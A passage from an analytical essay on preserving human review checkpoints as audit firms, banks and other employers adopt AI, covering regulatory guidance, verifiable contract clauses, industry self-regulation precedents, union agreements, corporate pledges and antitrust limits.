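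| US audit standards | Second reviewer before release | Required | The partner and the firm's leaders |
| Internal audit standards | Head of internal audit, or a delegate, approves the report | Required | Head of internal audit |

None of these standards requires a person to read a minimum share of what an AI has processed.

### The British guidance on AI agents

Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has gone into more detail. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published in March, advises the technical teams that build AI tools at audit firms. It covers three risks to the quality of an audit:

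- **Deficient output.** The AI gets something wrong, or someone gives it the wrong task. For example, a tool that judges a company's financial controls one at a time may overlook a weakness that they share.
- **Misuse of output.** An auditor misunderstands a correct result. She might treat a summary of the leases in a set of contracts as a summary of everything in them, and miss other obligations.
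- **Non-compliant methodology.** The firm's own audit method relies on the tool for more than auditing standards allow. This can happen when AI reads every item but establishes less about each one than an auditor would.

A firm can reduce the risk of deficient output by designing the system well, testing it before release (which the FRC calls certification), training staff and restricting how they use it, and having people review its work. The FRC treats these measures partly as substitutes. If a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, the firm may need less review. The firm may even accept more faulty outputs if the AI still lowers the overall risk of missing a serious error in the accounts. The FRC leaves the mix of measures to professional judgement.

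It does describe what a good review involves. Reviewers need the competence to spot mistakes, should know the tool's typical failures, and may need to form their own view to compare with the AI's output. This covers skill and much of what a reviewer needs to know, but sets no minimum for review time or for the share of outputs a person must see. The FRC also defines a "human in the loop" broadly, to include anyone who directs, authorises or reviews the system while it runs, so a person who only gives an agent its goal would qualify.

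Two imaginary cases in the guidance show how far a firm can reduce human review on its own judgement. In the first, AI summarises a company's board minutes, and the auditor must also read the minutes themselves. The firm considered dropping this step but doubted that current models were consistent enough. It also judged that reading the minutes was a more efficient way to gain confidence than building a more elaborate system. Both reasons depend on the quality and cost of AI, so a firm with a better model could drop the step and still follow the guidance.

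In the other case, AI reads a company's sales contracts and scores each one for the risk that the company has recorded revenue wrongly. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold the firm sets. Nobody routinely checks each score, but the AI can refer uncertain cases to a person, and auditors are supposed to watch for signs that it has misjudged the rest.

Suppose a company has 1,000 contracts and has recorded revenue wrongly on 20 of them. With a low threshold, the tool selects 100 contracts for the auditor to test, including 16 of those 20. With a higher threshold, it selects 50, including 12 of the 20. If each test takes two hours, the higher threshold saves 100 hours, but eight contracts with errors go untested instead of four. An auditor still tests every contract the tool selects, the partner still signs the report, and the client sees no change except perhaps a lower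 fee.

*How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the British accountants' body ICAEW, reports some criticism from within the profession. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, was disappointed to find only one paragraph on automation bias, though the guidance also mentions it briefly elsewhere. The guidance excludes the gradual loss of human expertise from its scope, and Clark worries about AI's long-term effect on auditors' judgement. He also wanted advice on what to ask suppliers, since most AI tools in auditing are new features of products that firms already use. His colleague Ian Pay pointed out that small firms do not have the specialist teams that the guidance assumes.

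### Keeping the auditor independent

AI also gives auditors something new to offer their clients. An auditor whose software has processed every transaction may notice that the company overpays a supplier, and the company may value that finding more than the audit itself. In November 2026 the FRC issued guidance on telling clients what the technology found and on letting them use the technology.

*FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) describes the four threats to independence that the guidance identifies. The auditor may end up helping to run the company (the management threat) or have to judge its own earlier work (self-review). It may also gain financially from the advice (self-interest) or grow too close to the managers (familiarity). Self-interest is the threat most closely tied to competition, because an auditor that shows off technology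 the client lacks may appear to be seeking future work. *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the risk is greater when the work behind the advice is not part of the audit.

This guidance explains existing rules and adds none. It doesn't require a formal record of every piece of advice, or restrict findings that the auditor must report anyway, such as serious weaknesses in financial controls. It could discourage audit firms from competing through free advice, but they can still compete by charging less, and the company still pays its own auditor. The Gujarat trial suggests that this payment arrangement can do more harm than unclear ethics rules.

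### Accountability without a required amount of checking

The FRC guards against careless use of AI mainly by keeping people responsible. It states in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that "the human auditor is always accountable". An audit firm cannot excuse a missed fraud by blaming its software, so it has a good reason to test the software before using it. But the firm may still reduce its checks if it expects the resulting errors to be rare and hard to discover.

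Suppose that a lighter review saves an audit firm £20,000 per audit and makes it miss a serious error in one more audit out of every 200. If one in ten of those misses is discovered, the firm is caught once in every 2,000 audits, and the penalty would have to exceed £40 million to outweigh the savings. If the rules set a minimum amount of review and inspectors examined one audit in ten, they could penalise the light review itself without waiting for an error. A penalty of just over £200,000 would then be enough, provided that inspectors could recognise a light review.

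These invented figures leave out reputation, lawsuits and the risk that a partner loses her licence. All three make accountability more effective, but most of them also depend on someone discovering the error. The employees who signed foreclosure affidavits in bulk were personally accountable because they had sworn to the facts, but they still did not read the files.

Inspectors can still challenge a light review when the rule is flexible. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) explains that an auditor must record the use of an AI tool in the audit file, although the firm can keep much of the information about how it built and tested the tool in central records. An inspector can therefore ask for the firm's reasons, but she must show that its judgement was unreasonable, and she will probably compare it with what other firms do. If every firm raises its threshold for testing contracts a little each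 year, no firm will stand out. Without a minimum standard, inspectors can penalise a firm that falls far behind its rivals but can do little to stop all firms from reducing their testing together.

Professional ethics may restrain individuals when their firm is under pressure. ICAEW has revised its code of ethics to cover technology, and the law firm Kingsley Napley (2025) says the changes could have more serious consequences for accountants than the FRC's guidance on AI. A British accountancy group drafted a statement on the ethical use of AI in June 2026, according to ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit*. An accountant could cite such a code when refusing to approve work she had no time to read. She would have a stronger case if the code or an audit standard specified how much she had to read.

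### Flexible rules and a minimum

Flexible rules have advantages. If a regulator had fixed the amount of human review in 2024, it would have based the requirement on chatbots, but auditors now use agents. A fixed step can also become a formality that adds little beyond a signature, when the auditor's time might be better spent testing 20 more contracts. And if AI reads contracts more accurately than people do, requiring people to read them could make audits worse and more expensive.

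These are good arguments against prescribing every step, but regulators could still set a minimum based on results. For example, they could require auditors to test a small random sample of whatever the AI has set aside. In the contract example, the higher threshold leaves 950 contracts untested, eight of them wrong. A random 2% would be 19 contracts and take 38 hours. The sample in a single audit has only about a 15% chance of including a wrong contract, but over 20 similar audits the chance of finding at least one is about 96%, so an audit firm would soon learn that its tool was missing errors. Firms would keep most of the savings, and a firm whose tool missed almost nothing could use its sample results to ask the regulator for a smaller sample.

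Another option is to plant errors in the work under review and require reviewers to find a certain share of them. Reviewers who approve work without checking it would fail this test, though they could satisfy a rule that only counts signatures. Someone other than the firm should choose the errors, so that all firms have to meet the same target with errors of similar difficulty.

In December 2026 the FRC moved slightly in this direction by publishing two papers on managing audit quality, one of them about monitoring (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on audit quality management systems*). The monitoring paper gives examples of how a firm can choose what to monitor and when, and of evidence that its controls are working. In its 2025 review, the FRC found that the six largest firms lacked such monitoring. But the papers only illustrate what firms can do, and a firm that prefers not to know how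 many errors its reviewers miss can probably still avoid finding out.

A required minimum of human checks is most useful where errors are expensive, outsiders bear the cost, and the errors take years to appear. Auditing meets all three. For work where errors show up within days, a flexible rule is probably enough, because the firm will find out if it has cut too many checks.

### Who writes the standards

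Companies that use AI often help write the standards for it. The FRC (2025) developed its first AI guidance with a working group that drew on technical experts from across the audit profession. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna, a director at the audit firm RSM UK, belonged to the group when it contributed to the March 2026 guidance. The IAASB's expert group includes industry leaders as well as regulators. ISO's members are national standards bodies, which usually rely on specialists whose employers pay for their time.

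Regulators need advice from people who work at audit firms, because few others know how the tools behave in a real audit. But the firms save money when a standard lets them decide how much to review, and the investors who would suffer from a missed fraud are less likely to have an expert involved. Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in* quotes comments to the PCAOB in which one contributor recommended guidance in the short term and possible changes to the standards later. That order is sensible while the technology is changing quickly, but it also suits firms that want to delay binding rules.

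Firms that take part in setting standards may sometimes want strict ones, because a firm that already pays for careful review would gain from a rule that made its rivals pay too. In the American consultation, lawmakers, financial regulators and investors, as well as auditors, wrote to the PCAOB, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

### Who pays for the certificate

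ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses a certification firm, pays it, and decides which of its operations the certificate will cover. The certifier usually returns every year and carries out a full review every three years. A bank could get a certificate that covers its customer-service chatbot but not its alert review, and customers who saw the certificate on its website might not realize that alert review was left out.

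A certifier has much the same incentive to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had before the trial, since a strict one may lose the client. Supervision by national accreditation bodies should reduce this problem. But *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. A customer that relies on a certificate could reduce the problem by choosing and paying the certifier itself.

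ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good evidence on whether certified firms keep better checks, but researchers have studied ISO's older standards. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared more than 3,000 American industrial sites and found that those certified to ISO's environmental management standard cut their air pollution more than the others. The result held after they accounted for each site's past emissions and legal compliance. Sites that wanted to become cleaner may still have been more likely to seek certification, although they tried to correct for this too.

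In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that sales and employment grew faster at those that adopted ISO's quality-management standard than at similar companies, but the total cost of injuries to the adopters' workers did not fall. So a certificate may help a firm win customers without reducing the harm the firm does to others. The environmental result is more encouraging, but American regulators were already measuring pollution at those sites and could punish the worst offenders. There is no similar measurement of the money launderers that a bank misses.

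## Whether firms could agree to keep human checkpoints

Firms that want to keep their human checks could act without waiting for a standards body to require them. In a deployer-side agreement, adopting firms would agree with one another, or with their workers or customers, to keep specified human checkpoints. As far as competition law allows, the parties could back the agreement with inspections and penalties, which most standards lack. They would first have to write a meaningful commitment, and then keep one another from breaking it.

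### What the agreement would have to say

A bank's promise to "keep humans in the loop" commits it to almost nothing. A usable agreement names the decisions it covers, such as every closure of a money-laundering alert, and includes a way to tell whether a person has really checked them. Firms could use one or more of four clauses.

The simplest clause requires a named person to approve each decision. An inspector can confirm this from the bank's records in minutes, but the person can approve every file without reading it, as the employees who signed foreclosure affidavits did. The clause still gives that person the formal power to refuse, and investigators know whom to question if the decision turns out badly.

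A minimum review time makes it harder to approve alerts without reading them. If a bank investigator has to take at least ten minutes over each alert, she can close 48 in an eight-hour day, not 400. The bank's software can record when she opened and closed each alert but not what she did in between, so she could leave ten open at once. An inspector can catch this by adding up the minutes, since 400 ten-minute reviews would take 67 hours. A fixed minimum also wastes time on obvious false alarms and may be too short for a difficult case that needs an hour.

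Firms could instead agree on a ratio of checkers to cases, which an inspector can verify from payroll and case counts. The number of checkers required then depends on what counts as a case. At one investigator for every 40 alerts a day, a bank with 4,000 daily alerts needs 100 investigators. If its AI closes 3,000 of those alerts first and the agreement counts only the remaining 1,000, the bank needs 25. The bank could also merge several alerts into one case to lower the count, or keep the required investigators but give them other duties.

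The fourth clause sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, which an outsider tests by planting errors, as in sentinel auditing. This comes closest to measuring what the agreement is meant to achieve, but the test needs enough planted errors to be reliable. With 100 planted errors and a pass mark of 50, a firm whose reviewers catch 60% of errors will fail less than 2% of the time, and one whose reviewers catch 40% will pass less than 3% of the time. With 20 planted errors and a pass mark of ten, those figures rise to 13% and 24%. Reviewers could also pass by rejecting everything, so the clause has to limit how many correct decisions they overturn.

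| Clause | How an outsider can verify it | How a firm can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Named approver | Approval records | Have the person approve files unread |
| Minimum review time | Software logs | Leave files open without reading them |
| Ratio of checkers to cases | Payroll and case counts | Redefine a case, or give checkers other work |
| Tested detection rate | Errors planted by an outsider | Learn to spot the tests, or give them to the best reviewers |

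A tested rate is the hardest of the four to meet with a token effort, and it lets each firm choose the cheapest way to meet it. But that may be a second AI with no person involved. This should be acceptable if the parties care only about catching errors, but if they also want someone who can refuse an order or testify later, they need to add a named approver.

Two banks might promise not to close any alert until a named investigator with access to the full transaction records has approved closing it. They might also promise that their investigators will catch at least 50 of 100 errors planted each year by a tester neither bank chose. These promises should come up for renewal every couple of years, in case better AI has made the human check a waste of money.

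### Ten audit firms, one of which leaves

In a hypothetical market, ten audit firms of equal size each carry out 1,000 audits a year and earn a profit of £10,000 on each audit. They agree to keep a careful review that catches 60% of errors and costs £5,000 more per audit than a light review that catches 20%. One audit in 100 contains a serious error, so a firm misses four a year with the careful review and eight with the light one. Each missed error does £3 million of harm. As in the opening game, the firm that misses it bears 20% of the harm and outsiders bear half. The other nine firms together bear 30%, because a scandal at one auditor makes investors trust all of them less.

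A firm that leaves the agreement and switches to the light review saves £5 million a year. Its four extra missed errors cost it £2.4 million, so it gains £2.6 million. Those errors also cost each of the other nine firms £0.4 million. The table shows the effect of more firms leaving, in millions of pounds a year, compared with all ten keeping the agreement.

| Firms that have left | Each firm that stays | Each firm that has left |
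|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | −1.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | −2.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | – | −1.0 |

If all ten firms leave the agreement, each loses £1.0 million. The remaining firms can tolerate one or two departures, because losing £0.8 million is still better than losing £1.0 million. After a third departure, they would do better to disband. The agreement therefore needs at least eight of the ten firms, and even then each member would gain by being one of the two outside.

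A firm that leaves the agreement might also cut its fee. If a discount of £2,000 per audit wins it 30 clients from each of the other nine firms, its gain rises to about £3.5 million and each rival's loss doubles to about £0.8 million. If two firms did this, each of the other eight would lose about £1.6 million, so the agreement could then hold after only one departure.

A firm could also stay in the agreement and secretly switch to the light review, which would save it just as much without harming its reputation. The annual test is a good safeguard against this, because reviewers who catch 20% of errors have almost no chance of finding 50 out of 100.

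Punishing the firm is harder. A firm that leaves gains £2.6 million a year, so it would recover a forfeited deposit of £5 million in less than two years. Losing clients could be a stronger penalty. If the tester published the results and a firm that left lost about 21% of its clients, leaving would no longer be profitable. But a company's managers may not mind a lenient auditor, so this penalty depends on investors and lenders insisting on a careful one.

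If ten audit firms agree to keep human checkpoints, an eleventh that enters the market with a light review does the same damage as a firm that leaves the agreement. The ten cannot hold the newcomer to an agreement it never made. A regulator can impose requirements on it, as can a lender that refuses accounts from any auditor without a test result.

An agreement among firms to keep human checkpoints is likely to last only if the firms can detect breaches, the penalties exceed the gain from cheating, most of the market joins, and newcomers face the same terms. Older industry agreements have met these conditions to very different degrees.

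### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another. An accident at one company therefore hurt its careful rivals too. Nash, who studied trade associations' codes, observes that associations have imposed them in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

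The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so.

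In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members and found no sign that the programme improved its members' performance. Companies that were dirty for their line of business were more likely to belong. From 1990 to 1996, members reduced their emissions relative to their sector more slowly than non-members did. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox accounted for lasting differences between companies, so it isn't evidence that the programme made its members worse.

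The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies did, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The statistical models explained little of the variation in how fast companies improved. Responsible Care also covered matters that King and Lenox did not measure, such as transport and workplace accidents. But an outsider could easily have overestimated the programme's effect, because emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and a member could advertise a large reduction that it might have made anyway.

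Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, sorts the difficulties into three kinds. The worst firms may join to hide their record (adverse selection), members may sign and then do little (moral hazard), and firms outside may benefit from the better reputation without contributing (free riding). The first two would seriously threaten a checkpoint agreement with a weak clause. King and Lenox warn that membership can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike, and can help a company argue after an accident that it followed accepted practice. If a pledge required only a named approver, a member bank whose investigators approve everything without reading it could defend itself in the same way.

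The industry tightened the programme. A representative told The Duke Chronicle (2002) that the industry had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. He found that the more successful programmes rely on outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, often use third parties to check compliance, and give members a forum for changing the rules.

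### Nuclear operators and garment buyers

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They had a strong reason to watch one another, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other operators. It compares the results in front of the companies' chief executives, so those whose plants do badly have to face their peers.

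Plant operators risked regulatory action as well as embarrassment. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. They cite work by Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful and described the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Rees also noted that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them. An operator that spent more on safety was therefore unlikely to lose customers to a cheaper one, a risk that audit firms and banks do face.

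It is hard to say how much of the improvement in nuclear safety came from INPO, because the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, so the public cannot check them. Inspections can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor. The damage had developed over years while both INPO and the commission were inspecting the plant.

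The Bangladesh Accord bound competing clothing brands to safety rules in a large industry without a strong local regulator. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, brands and international trade unions signed the Accord, a five-year agreement on fire and building safety. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and it covered about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings. Brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs, and the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its promises.

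The unions did so twice in 2016, claiming that two brands had not made their suppliers carry out repairs on time or helped to pay for them. Both brands settled, and the second agreed to pay $2.3 million. By 2019, according to the Accord, factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards that the first inspections found. Most factories had missed their original deadlines. Factory owners complained that foreign buyers demanded expensive repairs while still pressing for low prices, and the government wanted inspections returned to local control. In 2020 a new Bangladeshi body took over the inspections, with factory owners on its board.

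| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Each company graded itself | INPO's inspection teams | Independent engineers |
| Penalty | Expulsion, which nobody had suffered | Pressure from peers, and referral to the regulator | Arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories |
| Who took part | Companies that produced most of the output | All the operators | Over 200 brands, but not every buyer |
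| Newcomers | Could stay outside | Needed a licence from the regulator | Covered if they supplied a member brand |

Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, but in both of the more successful ones, someone outside the group of competitors could impose a penalty. The Accord is the more useful model for firms that adopt AI, because the factories' customers set the terms for all of them and the factories did not have to police one another. Large investors could similarly demand tested reviews from every auditor whose opinion they rely on, and a new auditor would have to pass the test to win work.

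All three agreements also followed a highly visible disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects that an AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island would damage the reputation of all the leading AI developers. A fraud that an AI-assisted audit missed might do the same to audit firms. Banks may never feel such pressure, because the money launderers they miss are rarely discovered.

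### Agreements with workers

A bank cannot see whether its rival's investigators read their files, but the investigators know. Unions are therefore well placed to enforce a checkpoint agreement, and union contracts are already legally binding. But a union mainly wants to protect its members' jobs, which is a different aim from preserving checkpoints. A bank could keep a promise not to lay anyone off while moving all its investigators to sales and leaving the alerts to AI. If it instead promised human approval of every closure, it could still cut its investigators from 100 to 20 and have each approve five times as many.

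Journalists at Politico won the clearest victory for a contract clause requiring human checks. Their 2024 contract required 60 days' notice of new AI tools that would materially affect their jobs, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. Politico then published AI summaries of live political events on its home page without human editing, and gave subscribers a tool that wrote reports of about 500 words with no editorial review. Both the summaries and the reports contained factual errors. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract, according to the union's account, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Politico agreed to shut down both tools, according to a later report, *Politico agrees to shut down both AI tools at center of landmark arbitration*.

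The clause worked because anyone could read the faulty summaries and see the breach. Even so, the ruling came 15 months after the first complaint. The union would have had a harder case if Politico had assigned an editor to glance at each summary for five seconds. A 2024 contract at the publisher Ziff Davis is a little more specific about who must check. According to Nieman Lab, it requires "the editorial review of human beings with editing responsibilities" for anything that generative AI creates, but it doesn't specify how thorough that review must be.

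Nurses have negotiated a right to disagree with AI. About 15,000 nurses went on strike in New York City in January 2026, and those at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals stayed on strike for 41 days, according to their union, NYSNA. WSWS (2026), a socialist news site hostile to the union's leaders, reports that the new agreement lets a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation use her own clinical judgment. The site criticizes the agreement for not stopping AI from eliminating nurses' jobs. The right to overrule the AI may matter more to patients than a jobs guarantee, provided enough nurses remain to use it. In a survey reported by Healthcare Brew, 29% of respondents said they could not override AI with their own judgment.

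Employers can also stall enforcement. The nurses' contract at another New York hospital, NewYork-Presbyterian Brooklyn Methodist, contains enforceable staffing standards, which are much like a ratio of checkers to cases. According to NYSNA, the hospital had greatly delayed complaints by rejecting one arbitrator after another, and the union had to add a term to stop this. A checkpoint agreement would need the same protection, because a firm would keep saving money while complaints were delayed.

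The most ambitious recent negotiation produced a softer clause. Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and hospital group, bargained with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its employees. In *AI and Technology* (2025), they agree that AI shall complement professional practice "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". An ability to intervene is weaker than a checkpoint because the decision can go ahead if nobody uses it, and "as appropriate" leaves open when a person has to look at all. A joint task force of five managers and five union representatives will discuss large AI projects, but it can only make recommendations.

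*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) is a first-hand account of these talks. Both sides considered human decision-making authority essential but differed somewhat on what it meant in practice. Management stressed that it had to adopt AI quickly to stay competitive. This is direct evidence that competition shapes what a firm will promise, though it does not show that Kaiser refused a stricter clause for that reason. Kochan and his colleagues regard the agreement as a landmark, but Kochan is not a detached judge, because he had presented a framework for involving workers in AI decisions to both sides before the talks began.

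Other contracts protect jobs but do not require anyone to review what AI produces. Under a 2026 agreement quoted by the teachers' union AFT (2026), Eastern Illinois University may not lay off union-represented staff as a direct result of generative AI. A Washington bookshop has promised its seven unionised workers that AI will not replace human labour, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026).

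The port contracts are mostly of this kind too. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Fortune (2025), citing an anonymous source, reports that the ports may introduce more technology but must hire new workers when they do. According to Supply Chain Dive, the contract also bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". The ban would probably still allow one person to watch several cranes on a screen, whether or not she could stop an accident in time. On the West Coast, S&P Global reported, a tentative deal set the number of mechanics at automated terminals. That ratio clause covers people who repair the machines, not people who approve what the machines do.

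Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly to stop AI from undermining their pay and credits. Under the contract that followed, text written by AI does not count as a writer's work, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit. Studios cannot require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if material they give them came from AI (The A.V. Club, *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*). Disclosure supplies information, one of the four requirements of a checkpoint, but no writer has the right to stop a script from going into production. The 2026 contract keeps these terms until May 2030, according to the writers' union (WGA, 2026). It also requires companies to notify the union when they license scripts to train commercial AI systems.

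Unlike the contracts at Politico and Kaiser, those in Hollywood and at the ports are in effect agreements among competitors, enforced by a union. The major studios bargain together, so none of them can undercut the others by using AI in ways the contract forbids. USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* likewise covers employers at ports along two coasts until September 2030. Politico has to edit its AI summaries, but rival publications do not have to edit theirs. If readers prefer speed to accuracy, Politico could lose business because of the requirement its journalists won.

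Few banks or audit firms in the United States have unions, so most workers who check alerts and accounts there can't use a union contract to protect human checks. Such contracts are more promising in countries where unions bargain for a whole industry. A contract covering all of a country's banks could set a minimum review time, and investigators could report a bank that ignored it.

### Existing pledges by firms that use AI

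American health insurers have come close to a deployer-side agreement. Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance, and patients and doctors suspect insurers of using AI to refuse it. In June 2025, dozens of insurers signed a six-part pledge to improve the process. Their trade association, AHIP (2025), says that medical professionals will continue to review every request that an insurer does not approve for clinical reasons. It calls this "a standard already in place", so the insurers were promising to keep an existing human check.

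The clause specifies a kind of reviewer and a class of decisions, which is more than most pledges do. It doesn't set a minimum review time or a way to check that the reviewer reads the file. It also covers only refusals, so an insurer can let AI approve requests by itself. That is sensible if the main danger is that patients go without treatment. Insurers don't need a pledge to make them watch for wrongful approvals, because those cost them money, whereas wrongful refusals save them money, at least at first.

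Enforcement has been weak. The American Hospital Association (2025) asked the government to monitor the insurers' progress. A year after the announcement, KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026) found that the public dashboards a federal official had talked about did not exist. Representative Greg Murphy, who had stood beside officials at the launch, said the pledge had "no teeth". AHIP points out that insurers have dropped the approval requirement for 6.5 million requests, a reduction of 11%, but it has not said which services this covers.

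Eight of the insurers did not sign a follow-up commitment on technology in April 2026. The commitment concerned electronic requests, not medical review, so the missing signatures do not show that these insurers had dropped the human check. When KFF Health News asked one of them, EmblemHealth, why it had not signed, it said it would. Publicity can evidently influence a firm when a breach is as easy to see as a missing signature, but a reporter cannot so easily find out how long a doctor spent reviewing a request before refusing it.

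A larger pledge in Europe, the AI Pact, includes human oversight as an option. Organisations that develop or use AI sign it to promise that they will prepare early for the European Union's AI Act. Its three core commitments are to adopt a strategy for governing AI, list the systems that the law is likely to treat as high-risk, and promote understanding of AI among staff (EU AI Office, 2024). A firm that uses AI may also choose to promise "concrete measures to ensure human oversight" of high-risk systems, but it agrees only to make its best efforts, to the extent feasible.

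More than 230 companies have signed the EU AI Pact, according to the European Commission, and over half have made additional commitments, such as human oversight. The pledges are not legally binding. Companies report on their own progress, and the Commission had received 105 reports by the pact's first anniversary. The pact could help firms prepare for the law, but it was not meant to hold them to checks that the law does not require, and each promise lapses once the relevant part of the AI Act applies. The French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a trustworthy AI* (2025) also relies on companies to assess themselves.

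None of these pledges sets a minimum review time, a ratio of checkers to cases or a tested detection rate. No public agreement among adopting firms is known to do so, though competitors could have made one privately. On the four conditions, the existing pledges look more like Responsible Care in the 1990s than like the Accord.

Large audit firms are probably the best candidates for a stronger agreement. Britain has only a handful of them, a regulator already inspects their files, and a newcomer needs years to win big clients. The firms would still need someone to punish any firm that left the agreement, and their clients are unlikely to do so because they want lower fees. Banks would find it harder to agree because there are thousands of them.

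## When competition law allows such agreements

When ten audit firms agree to keep a careful review, they also agree not to compete by offering a cheaper one. In the earlier example, the careful review costs £5,000 more per audit. If competition would have passed £4,000 of the saving from a cheaper review on to clients, the agreement costs clients £40 million a year over 10,000 audits. The extra review costs £50 million and prevents 40 missed errors, which would have done £120 million of harm, £60 million of it to outsiders and the rest to the audit firms. Society gains overall, but competition authorities are still suspicious because they see rivals agreeing to keep a cost that customers end up paying.

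Firms may also exaggerate the danger. A rule requiring many hours of human review would keep out a newcomer whose AI did the job well with less review. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) points to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restricted competition.

### What American courts will weigh

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract "in restraint of trade". Since every contract restrains somebody, courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements, such as those that fix prices, as illegal per se and prohibit them without studying the market. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", examining the market to decide whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition.

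Despite its name, the rule of reason does not let firms defend an agreement with just any reasonable argument. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its 69,000 members to quote a price until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would push engineers to offer the lowest price and then do inferior work, endangering the public. The argument for protecting human checkpoints is very similar.

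The Supreme Court rejected the society's defence, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The trial court had made no finding on whether price competition led to unsafe engineering, and the Supreme Court held that none was needed. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Many products can be dangerous, so an exception for all of them would amount to repealing the law. An industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress for it.

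Banks that agreed to keep human investigators could therefore not defend the agreement by proving that it helped them catch more money launderers. They would have to show that it helped competition, for example by giving customers information they could not previously compare. A published detection rate might do this, since a client who knows that one auditor catches 60% of planted errors and another 40% can choose between them on quality as well as price.

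The ruling restricts only agreements, so engineers acting on their own could still decline to quote an early price, and a bank can keep its investigators whatever its rivals do. The Court also accepted that ethical rules may regulate and promote competition among professionals. Two justices thought the majority had gone too far in suggesting that a professional body could never adopt an ethical rule that reduced competition overall. An agreement on how carefully to check also restricts firms less than the engineers' rule did, because it leaves them free to quote any price.

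### Standards and the packed meeting

American courts usually weigh the effects of technical standards instead of prohibiting them outright, because standards can help buyers know what they are getting and help products work together. A 2004 law confirms this approach for standards bodies with open and balanced procedures. If such a body notifies the government of its work, anyone who successfully sues it can recover only the actual damage, not the usual three times that amount. The law does not protect the companies that take part.

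Those companies can still abuse the process, as the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) shows. A private association of manufacturers, insurers, firefighters and others publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. The code approved steel tubes for electrical wiring, and in 1980 a manufacturer of plastic tubes asked for approval too. Steel companies packed the annual meeting with new members whose only role was to vote against the proposal, and it failed. According to the appeal judge, Lumbard, a jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which trebling would raise to $11.4 million.

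The steel companies claimed the immunity that firms enjoy when they lobby the government together, even for a law that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result. Obeying the association's rules did not protect the companies either. A standard can be expected to help competition only if safeguards stop interested members from biasing it.

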